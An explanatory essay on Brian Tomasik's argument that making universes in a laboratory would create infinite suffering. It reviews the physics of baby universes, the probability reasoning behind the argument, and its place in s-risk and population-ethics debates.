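# Brian Tomasik's "Lab Universes: Creating Infinite Suffering"

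## What the essay argues and where it stands in writing on future suffering

In "Lab Universes: Creating Infinite Suffering", the American writer Brian Tomasik argues that humans or their descendants might one day make new universes in a laboratory, and that this would create infinitely many lives of extreme suffering. A lab universe is a universe made deliberately from a small amount of matter. Physicists also write of "baby" or "child" universes. Nobody has made one, and Tomasik thinks the chance that anyone ever will is small, but too large to ignore because the harm would have no upper limit.

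Tomasik, who wrote his early work under the pen name Alan Dawrst, writes about ethics, animal welfare and the far future on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering. According to his biographical page, *Brian Tomasik*, he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, in 2013.

Tomasik had made the core of the argument by October 2008, when the blog Hoover Hog interviewed him as "Alan Dawrst" and asked about laboratory universes. The current essay quotes a book and an article from 2017 by the science writer Zeeya Merali, so he was still adding to it at least nine years later. The essay has no single date because Tomasik revises his pages often. In *About this site* (2018), he warns that an article's update date means only that he changed something in it, since he doesn't have time to reread the whole article. As a result, the essay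 includes physicists' opinions from the 1980s to 2017.

Tomasik's moral outlook changed shortly before the interview. In *History of This Website*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he writes that until 2006 he was a very ordinary utilitarian who judged acts by the balance of happiness over suffering they produce and thought it a moral priority to create new happy beings. That year he came to believe that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture. This put him within suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, the milder of these views allow an act that adds suffering only if it also brings about much more good, while the strictest hold that no amount of good makes up for certain intense kinds of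 suffering. The change matters here because new universes would presumably contain happy lives too, and an ordinary utilitarian would want to count them.

### The argument step by step

The argument draws on the cosmological idea of inflation, a period in which space expands exponentially because its energy density stays nearly constant as it grows. Since the energy doesn't thin out as ordinary matter does, an inflating region's total energy (leaving gravity aside) rises with its volume, and a speck can in principle grow into something as large as the universe we observe. This is why people take seriously the idea that a universe could begin in a laboratory.

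In eternal inflation, some patches of space stop inflating and become universes, while the space between them keeps inflating. A toy example shows how this can continue forever. Suppose that every length in the inflating region doubles with each tick of a clock, so that its volume grows eightfold, and that half of the new volume then stops inflating. The volume still inflating is four times as large as before. After ten ticks, it is about a million times its original size, and new universes have formed at every tick.

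Tomasik does not number his premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. It is physically possible to make a universe from a small amount of matter.
2. Someone will do so: human beings, their descendants, or artificial agents.
3. The new universe will start its own chain of eternal inflation, and so give rise to infinitely many universes.
4. Each of those universes has a chance above zero of containing suffering.
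5. Infinitely many of them will therefore contain it, and the total will be infinite.
6. To bring that about would be very wrong.

The first two premises are the doubtful ones, but Tomasik does not need either to be likely, because he multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. In the Hoover Hog interview he applies this method to insects. With about 10^18 of them alive, even a one-in-a-million chance that insects can suffer gives an expected number of suffering insects more than 100 times the number of human beings. He adds that few people reason this way when the probabilities are really small and the stakes really big, so he expects to find neglected problems in such cases. Lab universes are the extreme case, because any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected harm. He accepts the same reasoning in the interview when he defends Pascal's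 wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment should outweigh any finite sacrifice religious belief requires.

Multiplying probabilities by infinite stakes cannot by itself distinguish a reckless policy from a cautious one, because a one-in-ten chance of infinite suffering and a one-in-a-billion chance of it have the same infinite expected value. The method also gives the same weight to any other remote possibility with infinite stakes. One of the open research questions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Infinity in Ethics* is whether almost all the expected impact of our actions might then come from tiny probabilities of things nobody has yet thought of. A defender of Tomasik could instead use the simpler rule that a lower probability of the same infinite harm is better than a higher one. That rule is plausible, but it only compares different probabilities of one harm,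 so it cannot determine how much effort lab universes deserve compared with a famine.

Premise 3 supports the essay's claim that the suffering would be infinite. If inflation in the new universe ended everywhere, the experimenter would have made one universe, perhaps a very large one, and the claim would need some other support. The cosmologist Alan Guth, one of the pioneers of inflation, writes in his 1997 book *The Inflationary Universe* that a child universe made in a laboratory would set off its own eternal inflation. Tomasik relies on him and on Andrei Linde, another founder of the theory, for this premise.

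### From a small chance to infinite suffering

The move from premise 4 to step 5 relies on probability theory. Suppose each universe independently has a chance p = 10^-20 of containing some particular atrocity. The chance that none of N universes contains it is (1 − p)^N, which for so small a p is almost exactly e^(−Np). That chance is about 0.37 with 10^20 universes, 0.00005 with 10^21, and 4 × 10^-44 with 10^22. It approaches zero as N grows, and a smaller p only means that more universes are needed to bring it equally close to zero.

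The calculation above shows that the atrocity would happen at least once. To show that it would happen infinitely often, Tomasik cites the second Borel-Cantelli lemma. By this lemma, if the events in an infinite sequence are independent and the sum of their probabilities diverges (grows past every bound), then with probability one infinitely many of them occur. The reasoning is similar to the earlier calculation. After any given universe, whether the thousandth or the trillionth, infinitely many remain, so the chance that none of them contains the atrocity is again zero, and no universe is the last to contain it.

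Both conditions are necessary. If the chance fell by half from each universe to the next (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), the chances would add up to 1, and with probability one only finitely many of the universes would contain the atrocity. A constant p avoids this problem because the sum p + p + p + ... grows without limit, however small p is.

The assumption that the universes are independent is less secure. If a single coin toss decided whether every universe contained an atrocity, each would have a chance of one half and the sum would diverge, yet half the time there would be no atrocity anywhere. Lab universes could be similarly linked, because Tomasik quotes Linde's view that inflation which starts at a low energy density, as it often would in a laboratory, does not produce regions with different laws of physics. All the new universes would then share one set of laws. If those laws ruled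 out life, p would be zero in every universe and there would be no suffering. If they allowed life, the lemma would apply as before. The conclusion therefore holds with probability one only if the new universes have laws under which suffering can arise. Such laws exist, since our own universe has them, but a laboratory might not reproduce them.

The essay reaches its conclusion through a stronger claim, which it then gives up. In "Many worlds in one" (2001), the physicists Jaume Garriga and Alex Vilenkin argue that only finitely many histories are possible for a universe of a given duration, such as the 13.7 billion years that Tomasik uses for the age of ours. An infinite collection can still leave out some possibilities, as Vilenkin points out in a later book. For example, the infinite sequence of odd numbers contains no even numbers. But random quantum processes during inflation set the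 starting conditions of each universe, so no similar rule excludes any of the possible histories. If there are finitely many histories and each has some chance of occurring, each occurs infinitely often. Tomasik infers that lab universes would include infinitely many exact repetitions of the Holocaust and infinitely many worlds in which Hitler won the war.

He then says that the finite list is not really important, and he is right. Suppose that the possible histories form a continuum, like the points on a line. A dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting one exact point, but it has a real chance of landing somewhere in a given stretch of the line. Likewise, any one exact history might have probability zero and never recur, but "this universe contains suffering" covers an enormous range of histories, and the lemma requires only that the whole range have a positive probability. Without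 Garriga and Vilenkin's premise, the argument still yields infinitely many genocides, provided that genocide has a positive probability, but it no longer guarantees an exact copy of any one of them.

Tomasik concedes in the Hoover Hog interview that the same mathematics also yields infinite happiness, but he gives a biological reason to expect that suffering would dominate. Simple sentient life, at the level of fish or invertebrates, seems much more likely to arise on a planet than intelligent life, and the smallest and most numerous animals tend to have far more offspring than can survive. Most of those offspring die before they mature, and many of the rest live only briefly. He says he would rather not exist than live a few weeks as a fly and die of venom in a spider's web. The strength of this argument depends on whether such animals feel anything. Tomasik put the probability that insects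 do at about 0.2 and called the scientific question unresolved. The claim that suffering would dominate also requires a rule for comparing shares of an infinite collection, because both totals are infinite and plain counting can't show that one exceeds the other.

### Lab universes among the risks of astronomical suffering

Writers on the far future use the term s-risk, short for suffering risk, for a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. This definition follows Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). Under the slightly different definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), the suffering must be significant relative to the future suffering that our actions can be expected to affect. Lab universes would qualify under either definition if Tomasik's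 premises hold. The second fits them rather well because it excludes from the comparison any suffering that nobody can influence, including any in universes that arise naturally.

Lab universes have only a marginal place in writing on future suffering, even in Tomasik's own. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated in 2019) lists four ways in which space colonization could multiply suffering. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets. Advanced civilizations might run simulations detailed enough to contain sentient minds. Their computing systems might depend on "suffering subroutines", component programs similar enough to the pain processes in our brains that we would count them as suffering. The fourth entry, "black swans", covers whatever nobody has foreseen. Lab universes are not listed separately, although Tomasik mentions a new discovery in physics as a possible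 black swan.

Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 percent that space colonization by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevents, without counting happiness. This is a personal judgment, but he argues that life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that harnessed more could run vastly more minds. Total suffering would then rise unless very few of those minds suffered. To the hope that humans might instead relieve the suffering of animals on other planets, which the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions", Tomasik replies that nobody has found any such animals, whereas we already know that life from Earth can suffer.

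A harder objection is that aliens might colonize our region of space if we do not, and might be crueller. In Tomasik's example, colonization has a value of −1 if aliens do it and −0.5 if it follows human values. Colonization from Earth has an even chance of ceasing to follow human values, which would also give −1, so its average value is −0.75. Staying at home has a value of −P, where P is the probability that aliens come instead. Colonizing is therefore better only if P is above 0.75, and he finds such a high probability hard to believe given how little anyone knows about alien civilizations. Some other inputs would reverse the answer, which he says is a main reason for his uncertainty.

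Despite the 70 percent, he advises against trying to stop colonization. Its opponents would have only a tiny chance of stopping it completely. They have a better chance of getting a good part of what they want through a bargain, in which they let others spread through space and the others take more care to prevent suffering. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of this game, the best strategies were never the first to betray. This advice carries over poorly to lab universes. Colonists can promise to treat their animals and simulations better, and others can hold them to it, but the maker of a lab universe could not intervene in it afterwards. The bargaining would therefore mostly be over whether to make it at all, or perhaps which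 physical laws to give it.

Mentions of lab universes are hard to find elsewhere in the s-risk literature. Sotala and Gloor sort the risks from superintelligent AI into suffering subroutines, "mind crime" (the mistreatment of conscious simulated beings) and "flawed realization" (a future that reaches technological maturity in a badly defective form), with no category for universe creation. It is also absent from the typology in the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, which divides s-risks into incidental (side effects of other aims), agential (intended by someone) and natural (occurring without anyone's action). A lab universe would partly fit both the incidental and natural categories, because its maker would cause the suffering as a side effect, but most of the suffering inside it would arise as it does in the wild.

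The 2016 article from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a powerful AI indifferent to suffering might fill space with it. A footnote adds that the stakes could be larger still if the pursuit of some goal led to the formation of baby universes, in the unlikely event that physics allows it. *Infinity in Ethics* opens its list of questions by asking how much difference it makes, if any, to avoid creating lab universes "in an already infinite sea of universes". The Center gave that whole page a priority of 6 out of 10. On the parent page, *Open Research Questions*, it gave suffering from controlled and uncontrolled AI a 10 and suffering-focused ethics an 8. The Center now describes both pages as out of date and directs readers to an agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI.

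The neglect is understandable by the field's own standards. Sotala and Gloor hold that a risk merits work only if its outcome would be severe, its probability is reasonable, and there is some way to make the outcome less likely or less bad. Lab universes surpass every other candidate in severity, but no one knows how probable they are, and people can do little about them today beyond argument and persuasion. Someone could accept all of Tomasik's reasoning and still decide to spend the next decade working on AI.

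Others disagree with Tomasik on three points. Physicists disagree about whether anyone could make a universe. People who value creating happy lives can deny that making one would be wrong, despite the suffering it would contain. And the researcher Carl Shulman doubts that new universes would change anything that matters if the multiverse, the collection of all universes, is already infinite.

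## Whether a universe could be made in a laboratory

Proposals for a lab universe usually begin with a false vacuum, a temporarily stable state of space with a high energy density that drives inflation. An experimenter would have to put a tiny region surrounded by ordinary space into that state and make it big enough to inflate. Nobody knows how to do this. Physicists have worked out much of what would happen after such a region formed, but they disagree about whether any physical process could produce one.

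### How a bubble becomes a universe

A false vacuum has negative pressure equal in size to its energy density (p = −ρ, in units where the speed of light is 1). When a region's volume grows by dV, its energy changes by −p dV, which here is +ρ dV, so its energy density stays constant as it expands. The negative pressure also makes gravity repulsive. In Einstein's theory, the expansion of a uniform region speeds up if ρ + 3p is negative, and for a false vacuum this sum is −2ρ. The region therefore expands exponentially. Cosmologists often assume that lengths in our universe grew by a factor of about e^60, or 10^26, during inflation. At constant density, this multiplies the volume, and so the energy, by about 10^78.

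In *How to create a universe*, McCabe explains why such a bubble would not swallow the laboratory. The pressure inside is lower than the pressure outside, so an observer in the laboratory would not see the bubble grow. It grows by making new space, as a blister on a rubber sheet could swell while the sheet around it stayed flat. From the laboratory, the neck connecting the bubble to the space outside looks like a black hole. The neck then narrows and closes, and McCabe compares the separation to a raindrop that hangs from a gable, stretches and falls. Nothing, not even light, could cross from the laboratory into the new universe before the neck closed.

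### Little mass, enormous density

The region must be at least about as large as the inflationary length, L = √(3c²/8πGρ), where ρ is now the mass density. Particle physicists usually express this density as an energy scale E, with ρ proportional to E^4. A common guess for the inflation of our own universe is E = 10^16 GeV, where one GeV is roughly the rest energy of a proton. At that scale, the density is about 2 × 10^81 grams per cubic centimetre and L is about 8 × 10^-30 metres. A sphere of that radius has a mass of (4/3)πL³ρ, or about 5 grams.

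Because L falls as 1/E², the mass also falls as 1/E²:

| Energy scale | Inflationary length | Mass in a sphere of that radius | Density (g/cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GeV | 8 cm | 5 × 10^28 g | 10^25 |
| 10^14 GeV | 8 × 10^-26 m | 50 kg | 10^73 |
| 10^16 GeV | 8 × 10^-30 m | 5 g | 10^81 |
| 10^17 GeV | 8 × 10^-32 m | 0.05 g | 10^85 |

Published figures agree with these to within roughly a factor of ten. Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman (2018), in *From Black Holes to Baby Universes*, quote an estimate of about 10 kilograms at 10^14 GeV. Linde, in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, gives about a hundred kilograms for one type of inflation and a few hundred-thousandths of a gram for another, which can start at the highest density that physicists consider meaningful. The very small masses in Tomasik's essay, a milligram quoted from Linde and a hundred-thousandth of a gram from a popular article,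 are for inflation near the Planck scale of about 10^19 GeV, where existing theories of gravity stop being reliable.

The obstacle is therefore the density rather than the mass. The density required at 10^16 GeV is about 10^67 times that of an atomic nucleus, which is about 10^14 grams per cubic centimetre. Colliders also fall far short, since five grams is equivalent to about 3 × 10^24 GeV and a proton collision at the Large Hadron Collider releases about 10^4 GeV. A black hole appears in these proposals because, by the formula for L, a sphere of radius L holds exactly the mass of a black hole of that radius. A five-gram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-23 seconds and release as much energy as a hundred kilotons of TNT. Ansoldi and colleagues doubt that an experimenter could tell whether such a black hole had contained a new universe, although one proposal is that it would radiate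 at a different rate.

### The missing singularity

In 1987 Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found a more basic difficulty than density, which McCabe sets out. A flash of light from a closed surface normally sends one wavefront inwards, which shrinks, and another outwards, which grows. In a large inflating region both can grow, because space expands faster than the inward light can close in. Physicists call such a surface "anti-trapped". Farhi and Guth used a time-reversed version of a theorem by Roger Penrose, by which a spacetime must have begun with a singularity (a place where the equations break down, as at the Big Bang) if it meets three conditions:

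1. No light ray meets negative energy.
2. Space is open and infinite, and its state at one moment fixes its whole history.
3. Space contains an anti-trapped surface.

All standard classical forms of matter meet the first condition, a laboratory in nearly flat space meets the second, and a bubble big enough to inflate meets the third. So a large bubble has to start from a singularity, and Guth remarked that "there do not appear to be any singularities available today." A bubble that starts without one is too small and collapses. Farhi and Guth also gave reasons to think that the result would hold for a less symmetrical bubble. They did not regard the black hole as an obstacle, since collapsing stars make black holes all the time. But the singularity of an ordinary black hole lies in the future of the matter that falls in, and under the theorem the bubble needs one in its past.

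The first condition is the most vulnerable, because quantum fields can violate it. In 1990 two groups (Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven; Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski) proposed using quantum tunnelling to exploit this. The bubble's radius behaves like a ball rolling up a hill. A small bubble expands, stops and falls back, but beyond the hill is another solution, in which the bubble expands forever. Quantum mechanics gives the ball a chance of passing through the hill. Someone in the laboratory would see the bubble reach its greatest size and disappear, with a black hole in its place. The experimenter would not need a singularity, because the starting bubble is small enough to make from ordinary conditions, at least in principle.

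Aguirre and Johnson, in *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles*, call the probability of this event "extraordinarily small". An experimenter could start with less mass, but Ansoldi and Guendelman (2006), in *Child Universes in the Laboratory*, note that this would lower the probability further. They also describe a gap in the calculation. Farhi, Guth and Guven could not find an ordinary geometry that connects the small bubble to the large one, so they had to use an object that covers some points several times and count some of its volume as negative.

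The starting bubble is also a problem. Linde pointed out that the only known way to make one is to heat a region until it changes into the false vacuum. In realistic models, the hot gas would then hold far more energy than the false vacuum, and a bubble full of it behaves quite differently from the empty one in the calculation. The 1990 papers also assumed a very thin bubble wall, and Linde knew of no case in the standard versions of the newer inflation models where that assumption works.

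Aguirre and Johnson calculated in 2005 how ripples on the wall grow as the bubble expands, and found that the bubble's shape may be unstable as well. At energy scales of 100 GeV and 10^14 GeV, even the smallest ripples that quantum mechanics allows grow large if the bubble starts at less than about a tenth of its maximum radius. The tunnelling calculation assumes a perfect sphere, so it no longer applies to such a bubble, and the distorted wall may release enough energy inside to prevent inflation. At 10^17 GeV the ripples stay small. Some bubbles at every scale remain round if they start near their maximum size, so the instability makes the experiment harder but doesn't rule it out.

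### A magnetic monopole as the seed

A false-vacuum bubble that fails to tunnel collapses at once, so tunneling, a rare event, has almost no time to happen. Sakai, Nakao and colleagues (2006), in *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?*, therefore proposed starting with a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole. In some theories, its core is a tiny region of false vacuum. Its magnetic charge can keep the monopole stable. In one of their examples, in units where the charge is 0.6, a monopole of mass 0.58 oscillates indefinitely, while one of mass 0.64 inflates. An experimenter might make the lighter monopole inflate by surrounding it with a shell of energy that falls in and adds mass.

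This would happen without tunnelling. The inflating region still has a singularity in its past, but the singularity lies inside the black hole and so in the experimenter's future. The experimenter therefore would not need to find one beforehand, provided that the inner part of the black hole survives small disturbances. Other physicists have argued that such disturbances grow without limit there, and Sakai and colleagues concede that this makes the physical meaning of their solution unclear.

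They also considered tunnelling from a stable monopole to an inflating one, and found it likely near the Planck scale. The exponent that suppresses tunnelling is proportional to 1/GH², where H is the expansion rate, and 1/GH² is about one at the Planck scale but about 3 × 10^11 at 10^16 GeV. Unless other features of the monopole compensate, tunnelling at 10^16 GeV would be extremely rare.

Nobody has detected a monopole. Particle collisions could in principle make one, but the monopoles that unified theories predict are far too heavy for present accelerators to produce. Ansoldi and colleagues mention a claim that accelerators planned for the coming decades might reach the energies needed for a baby universe. That would require gravity to be much stronger at tiny distances than at ordinary ones, as some versions of string theory predict.

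### Susskind's objection from the second law

Leonard Susskind argues in *Three Impossible Theories* (2021) that the tunnelling rate calculated in 1990 conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics. Entropy can fall from S_A to a lower value S_B, but only with a probability of about e^-(S_A − S_B). In a box of 10^24 gas molecules, for example, the chance that a tenth of the volume empties by itself is about e^(-10^23).

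Susskind applies this rule to everything within one observer's cosmological horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never affect that observer. Physicists give a black hole an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, and he assumes the same holds for the cosmological horizon. Our observable universe then has an entropy S_A of about 10^120. Suppose Alice falls asleep and Bob surrounds her with a shell of matter, which collapses into a black hole with her inside. If the tunnelling occurs, she wakes in a rapidly inflating space with a tiny horizon. For inflation at 10^16 GeV, that space has an entropy S_B of only about 10^12. The second law therefore permits the tunnelling with a probability of about e^(-10^120).

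The 1990 rate depends on S_B and on the shell, but not on S_A, so it would be the same for a parent universe of any size, even though a larger parent would lose more entropy. The argument also doesn't need Bob, because a random thermal fluctuation could produce the black hole with probability e^(-2πMR), where M is the mass of the black hole and R is the distance to the cosmological horizon. Relying on a fluctuation makes the whole event rarer, but not nearly rare enough, because S_A grows as R² and 2πMR grows only as R. For five grams in our universe, 2πMR is around 10^67, which is negligible compared with 10^120. The claimed rate is therefore too large by a factor of about e^(S_A).

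The rule for black holes has strong support from string theory, but Susskind calls its extension to cosmological horizons a conjecture. He allows that it may be less certain for an observer who falls into a black hole, as Alice does. He concludes that either the tunnelling calculations or the conjecture must be wrong.

Under the rule physicists call "detailed balance", the ratio of the upward and downward transition rates between two states equals the exponential of their entropy difference. *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) lists the 1990 process as an exception to this rule and its interpretation as an open question. Céspedes, de Alwis and colleagues dispute Susskind's conclusion in *Quantum Transitions, Detailed Balance, Black Holes and Nothingness* (2023). Using the method of Fischler, Morgan and Polchinski, they found that flat space can tunnel to an inflating state at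 a finite rate. In their view, empty flat space is a single quantum state with zero entropy, so the transition does not have to destroy a vast amount of entropy.

This gives the laboratory proposal only limited support. When a black hole is present, as it would be in a laboratory, Céspedes and colleagues recover detailed balance only for a range of masses. Their cleanest results come from letting the mass shrink to zero. *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) notes that in this limit, oddly, the original space seems to play no part in creating the new universe. If so, an experimenter in that space would play no part either.

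Even if Susskind is probably right, e^(-10^120) is the wrong probability for Tomasik's argument. Someone who is 90 percent sure of Susskind's conjecture must still estimate how likely a lab universe is if the conjecture is false, and a 10 percent chance of that estimate will far exceed e^(-10^120). The objection might reasonably lower the probability of Tomasik's first premise by a factor of ten or a hundred, but hardly by more.

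### Simulations and wormholes in 2026

The physicists whose opinions Tomasik collected on the website Essays on Reducing Suffering were already divided. Alex Vilenkin thought creating a universe was possible in principle, while Guth said it seemed a little less likely than it had ten years earlier and was far from practical in any case. Two papers from 2026 clarify parts of the process but do not provide a way to do it.

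In July 2026, Brady, Baumgarte and Clough simulated a spherical bump in the field that drives inflation, with flat, empty space far away from it (*Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes*). They varied the bump's width and the curvature of space around it. A bump inflated only if its proper radius (the distance a ruler would measure) was more than about 2.5 inflationary lengths. Smaller bumps collapsed into black holes. At about five inflationary lengths, a bump achieved about 55 of the 60 e-folds (expansions by a factor of e) that a uniform universe would have had. In a large example, a throat formed between the inflating region and the flat space outside, on its way to pinching off a baby universe. If the energy scale of inflation is 10^16 GeV, a uniform sphere at the threshold radius would hold roughly 80 grams.

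This supports the picture of a bubble that makes its own space, and it does so without the thin wall that worried Linde. But the simulations begin with a region that is already expanding. Brady and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose this starting condition, that they know of no basic principle that motivates it, and that a region that began by contracting would always fail unless it violated the first of Farhi and Guth's conditions. An experimenter would have to cause the expansion, which the 1987 theorem forbids in classical physics.

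In *Birth of Inflationary Universes via Wineglass Wormholes and their No-Boundary Relatives*, Lavrelashvili and Lehners (2026) study how a quantum process could produce a new universe from flat space. They solve the equations in imaginary time, a standard way to study tunnelling, and find a geometry shaped like a wineglass. The base is the existing space, the stem is a narrow throat, and the new universe starts at the rim, the widest point. Earlier wormhole solutions ended at their narrowest point and produced universes that soon collapsed. A universe that starts at the rim expands instead, and it begins slightly larger than the minimum length needed for inflation.

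These wormholes require a suitable inflation field and special matter, which could be either axions (hypothetical particles) or an unusual spherical arrangement of magnetic fields. As the charge on this matter decreases, the stem gets thinner and the process more probable. At zero charge the stem vanishes and the new universe has no connection to the old one. Lavrelashvili and Lehners are puzzled that their wormholes could join any two regions of the space around us and that some should be common, so they ask whether the solutions are unstable or the special matter does not exist. The paper describes a spontaneous quantum event, so an experimenter would still have to find a way to cause it.

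### Whether one universe would lead to infinitely many

Even if somebody made a universe, inflation there would have to be eternal for Tomasik's third premise to hold, and his sources do not guarantee this. Linde thought that low-energy inflation yields only one set of physical laws, which leaves open whether the inflation is eternal. He hoped that the maker could choose those laws through the initial temperature, pressure and external fields, but he did not show how. The maker could leave a message only in the physical constants, because inflation would erase any other.

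With a false vacuum, inflation can be eternal at any energy scale. If the false vacuum decays at a rate Γ per unit of volume and time, the volume that has not yet decayed changes as exp[(3H − 4πΓ/3H³)t]. This volume grows forever if Γ is less than 9H^4/4π, or about 0.7 H^4. A long-lived false vacuum easily meets this condition, and new universes would keep forming even though they all had the same laws.

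The answer is different if inflation comes from a field that rolls slowly down a smooth slope. In each expansion time 1/H, the field rolls some distance downhill, and quantum fluctuations move it up or down at random by about H/2π. Inflation is eternal only where the random jumps are larger than the roll, so that some regions always climb back up. Brady and colleagues used the simplest such slope, V = ½m²φ². If m is about a millionth of the Planck mass, which roughly matches the ripples in the cosmic microwave background, the jumps exceed the roll only above about 2 × 10^17 GeV. At that scale, a sphere one inflationary length in radius holds about 10 milligrams. Linde's milligram seed would therefore inflate eternally in this model, but a five-gram seed would inflate for a while and then stop everywhere. It would produce one closed universe with a finite amount of suffering, and the Borel-Cantelli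 step would not apply.

Tomasik also considers a route to endless universes that does not depend on eternal inflation. The physicist Lee Smolin has suggested that every black hole gives birth to a new universe with constants similar to those of its parent. Universes that make many black holes would then leave the most descendants, in a kind of natural selection. Louis Crane and James Gardner have extended the idea to universes in which intelligent beings help universes reproduce. Tomasik thinks all this is very likely wrong, partly because information apparently cannot pass from a black hole into a new universe, so the constants could not be inherited. He still gives it a probability of "say, 0.1%" because our theories may be mistaken, but this number is an illustration and not the result of a calculation. If Smolin were right, a civilization would not need a false vacuum or a monopole to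 create universes, because every black hole it made would add one.

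## Whether making universes would be wrong, and who might do it anyway

If someone found a way to make a universe, the main objection would concern the beings living in it. In his essay on the Reducing Suffering website, Tomasik lists several moral principles against making one and does not choose between them. Some are rules of conduct, although he told the Hoover Hog that such rules interest him little and that he cares more about getting things done. He presumably includes them for readers whose ethics differ from his. Defenders of lab universes are likely to reply that the new universes would contain more happiness than suffering. If they were right, only some of his principles would still apply.

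### Tomasik's moral grounds

Tomasik begins with the vow "never again". Lab universes would contain endless repetitions of the Holocaust, and he asks whether your conscience would let you carry it out infinitely many times. "Carry out" is too strong, because the maker of a universe would not intend any murder and the murderers would bear the guilt. But knowingly setting up the conditions for a genocide is also wrong, and that is enough for the vow to apply, however happy everyone else was.

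He also argues that happiness and beauty do not justify the means, which here is the unavoidable creation of infinitely many torture victims. The torture would not strictly be a means, since the victims' pain would not cause anyone else's happiness. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, by contrast, the citizens' happiness depends on one child's endless agony. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unpublished draft from 2025, cites Omelas against the idea that it is enough for new beings to feel more pleasure than suffering in total. Tomasik needs the broader principle that nobody may create torture victims to benefit others, which would rule out creating a universe with even one victim.

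Tomasik states a weak version of the asymmetry between creating miserable lives and creating happy ones, in which creating a life of suffering is more wrong than failing to create a happy one. This only gives suffering extra weight. If a miserable life counts ten times as much as a happy one, a universe with a hundred happy lives for each miserable one is still good on balance. In the strict version, failing to create a happy life is not wrong at all, so the happy lives give no reason to make the universe, and the miserable ones are still a reason not to.

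Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, also allows enough happiness to outweigh suffering. Suppose that a life with welfare w adds 1 − e^(−w/10) to the value of a universe. A life at +10 then adds about 0.63 and a life at −10 subtracts about 1.72, so about 2.7 happy lives offset one miserable life. Other formulas give other ratios, but a prioritarian will always accept making a universe if the ratio of happy to miserable lives is high enough.

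Tomasik's list also includes "non-positive-focused utilitarianism", presumably meaning utilitarian views that don't aim at creating happiness. Someone who thinks only suffering counts would reject any universe with suffering in it. The last item, the wrongness of "playing god", would apply equally to a universe of pure bliss.

### The problem of evil with a human creator

Theologians have long asked how a good god could create a world with so much suffering. Tomasik asks the same question about humans who would create universes. He imagines a torture victim in a lab universe who screams "Why God? Why?" and wonders what answer we could give her. In Reducing Suffering's *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, he asks a similar question of people who would create new ecosystems.

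The comparison is imperfect because an all-powerful god could have made a better universe or step in to help, and a physicist could probably do neither. But the physicist could still choose not to make a universe. So the question is whether a universe like ours is better than nothing, and some theists think it is. According to the "multiverse theodicy", God made every universe that is better than nothing, including ours despite its evils. A defender of lab universes could similarly argue that any universe better than nothing is worth adding.

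Li and Saad (2023), in *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics*, deny that adding a worthwhile universe always makes the whole better. To illustrate their argument with numbers, suppose there are ten perfect universes worth 100 each, and ours is worth 10. If adding a worthwhile universe always helps, the ten plus ours are better than the ten alone. The average value of the eleven is about 91.8. Eleven universes each worth slightly more than that would be better still, since the total and the average are higher and the distribution is equal. We can then add another universe like ours, level the values again, and keep repeating both steps. If each levelling raises the total only very slightly, almost 900 rounds produce about 900 universes worth roughly 11 each, all with wars and famines nearly as bad as ours. By this reasoning, they are better than the ten perfect ones. Li and Saad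 find that repugnant and conclude that at some step, adding a worthwhile universe made things worse.

A universe can therefore be better than nothing without being good to add to those that already exist. This helps Tomasik only a little. Li and Saad grant for the sake of argument that our universe is worth creating, which he would deny. They also start with finitely many universes, because an infinite collection may have no average, and with perfect ones, whereas a physicist would be adding to a collection that already includes ours.

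One way to avoid the repugnant conclusion would also undermine Tomasik's case. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist either way. Nobody in a lab universe would otherwise exist, so on this view making one could be neither good nor bad, even if it contained only torture. Li and Saad note that the view has well-known difficulties.

### Whether suffering would outweigh happiness

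Some of Tomasik's principles would permit a universe with enough happiness in it, so he also needs his 2008 argument that suffering would predominate. That argument rests mainly on the many small animals that die young. In a stable population, a pair of fish that lays 1,000 eggs has, on average, two offspring that survive to breed, and the other 998 die early. Suffering then predominates if an early death is more than about 1/500 as bad as a surviving adult's life is good.

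But many of the 998 die as eggs or tiny larvae. If they feel nothing, their deaths add no suffering, and the answer depends on the rest. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) suggests that such short lives would put average welfare very close to zero, though probably below it if welfare consists of pleasure and pain.

The doubt about insects is less damaging, because Tomasik's argument could rest on fish instead, if fish can suffer. The philosopher Gary O'Brien estimates that wild vertebrates outnumber humans by between a thousand and a hundred thousand to one, or perhaps much more (O’Brien (2024)). Most of these vertebrates are fish. O'Brien assumes in the same paper, without arguing for it, that most wild animals have bad lives. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* mentions a few writers, including Heather Browning and Walter Veit, who think that pleasure may predominate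 in nature, but finds their evidence too weak to settle the matter.

In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021), O'Brien argues that structural features of natural selection explain why suffering is so common on Earth and make it predictable on other planets too. The 2025 draft adds that pain is a useful adaptation, since punishment seems to guide behaviour better than reward does. Both arguments generalize from one planet, and evolution might take a different course elsewhere. Still, they should apply to any lab universe where organisms reproduce and compete for scarce resources, even if its physical constants differ from ours.

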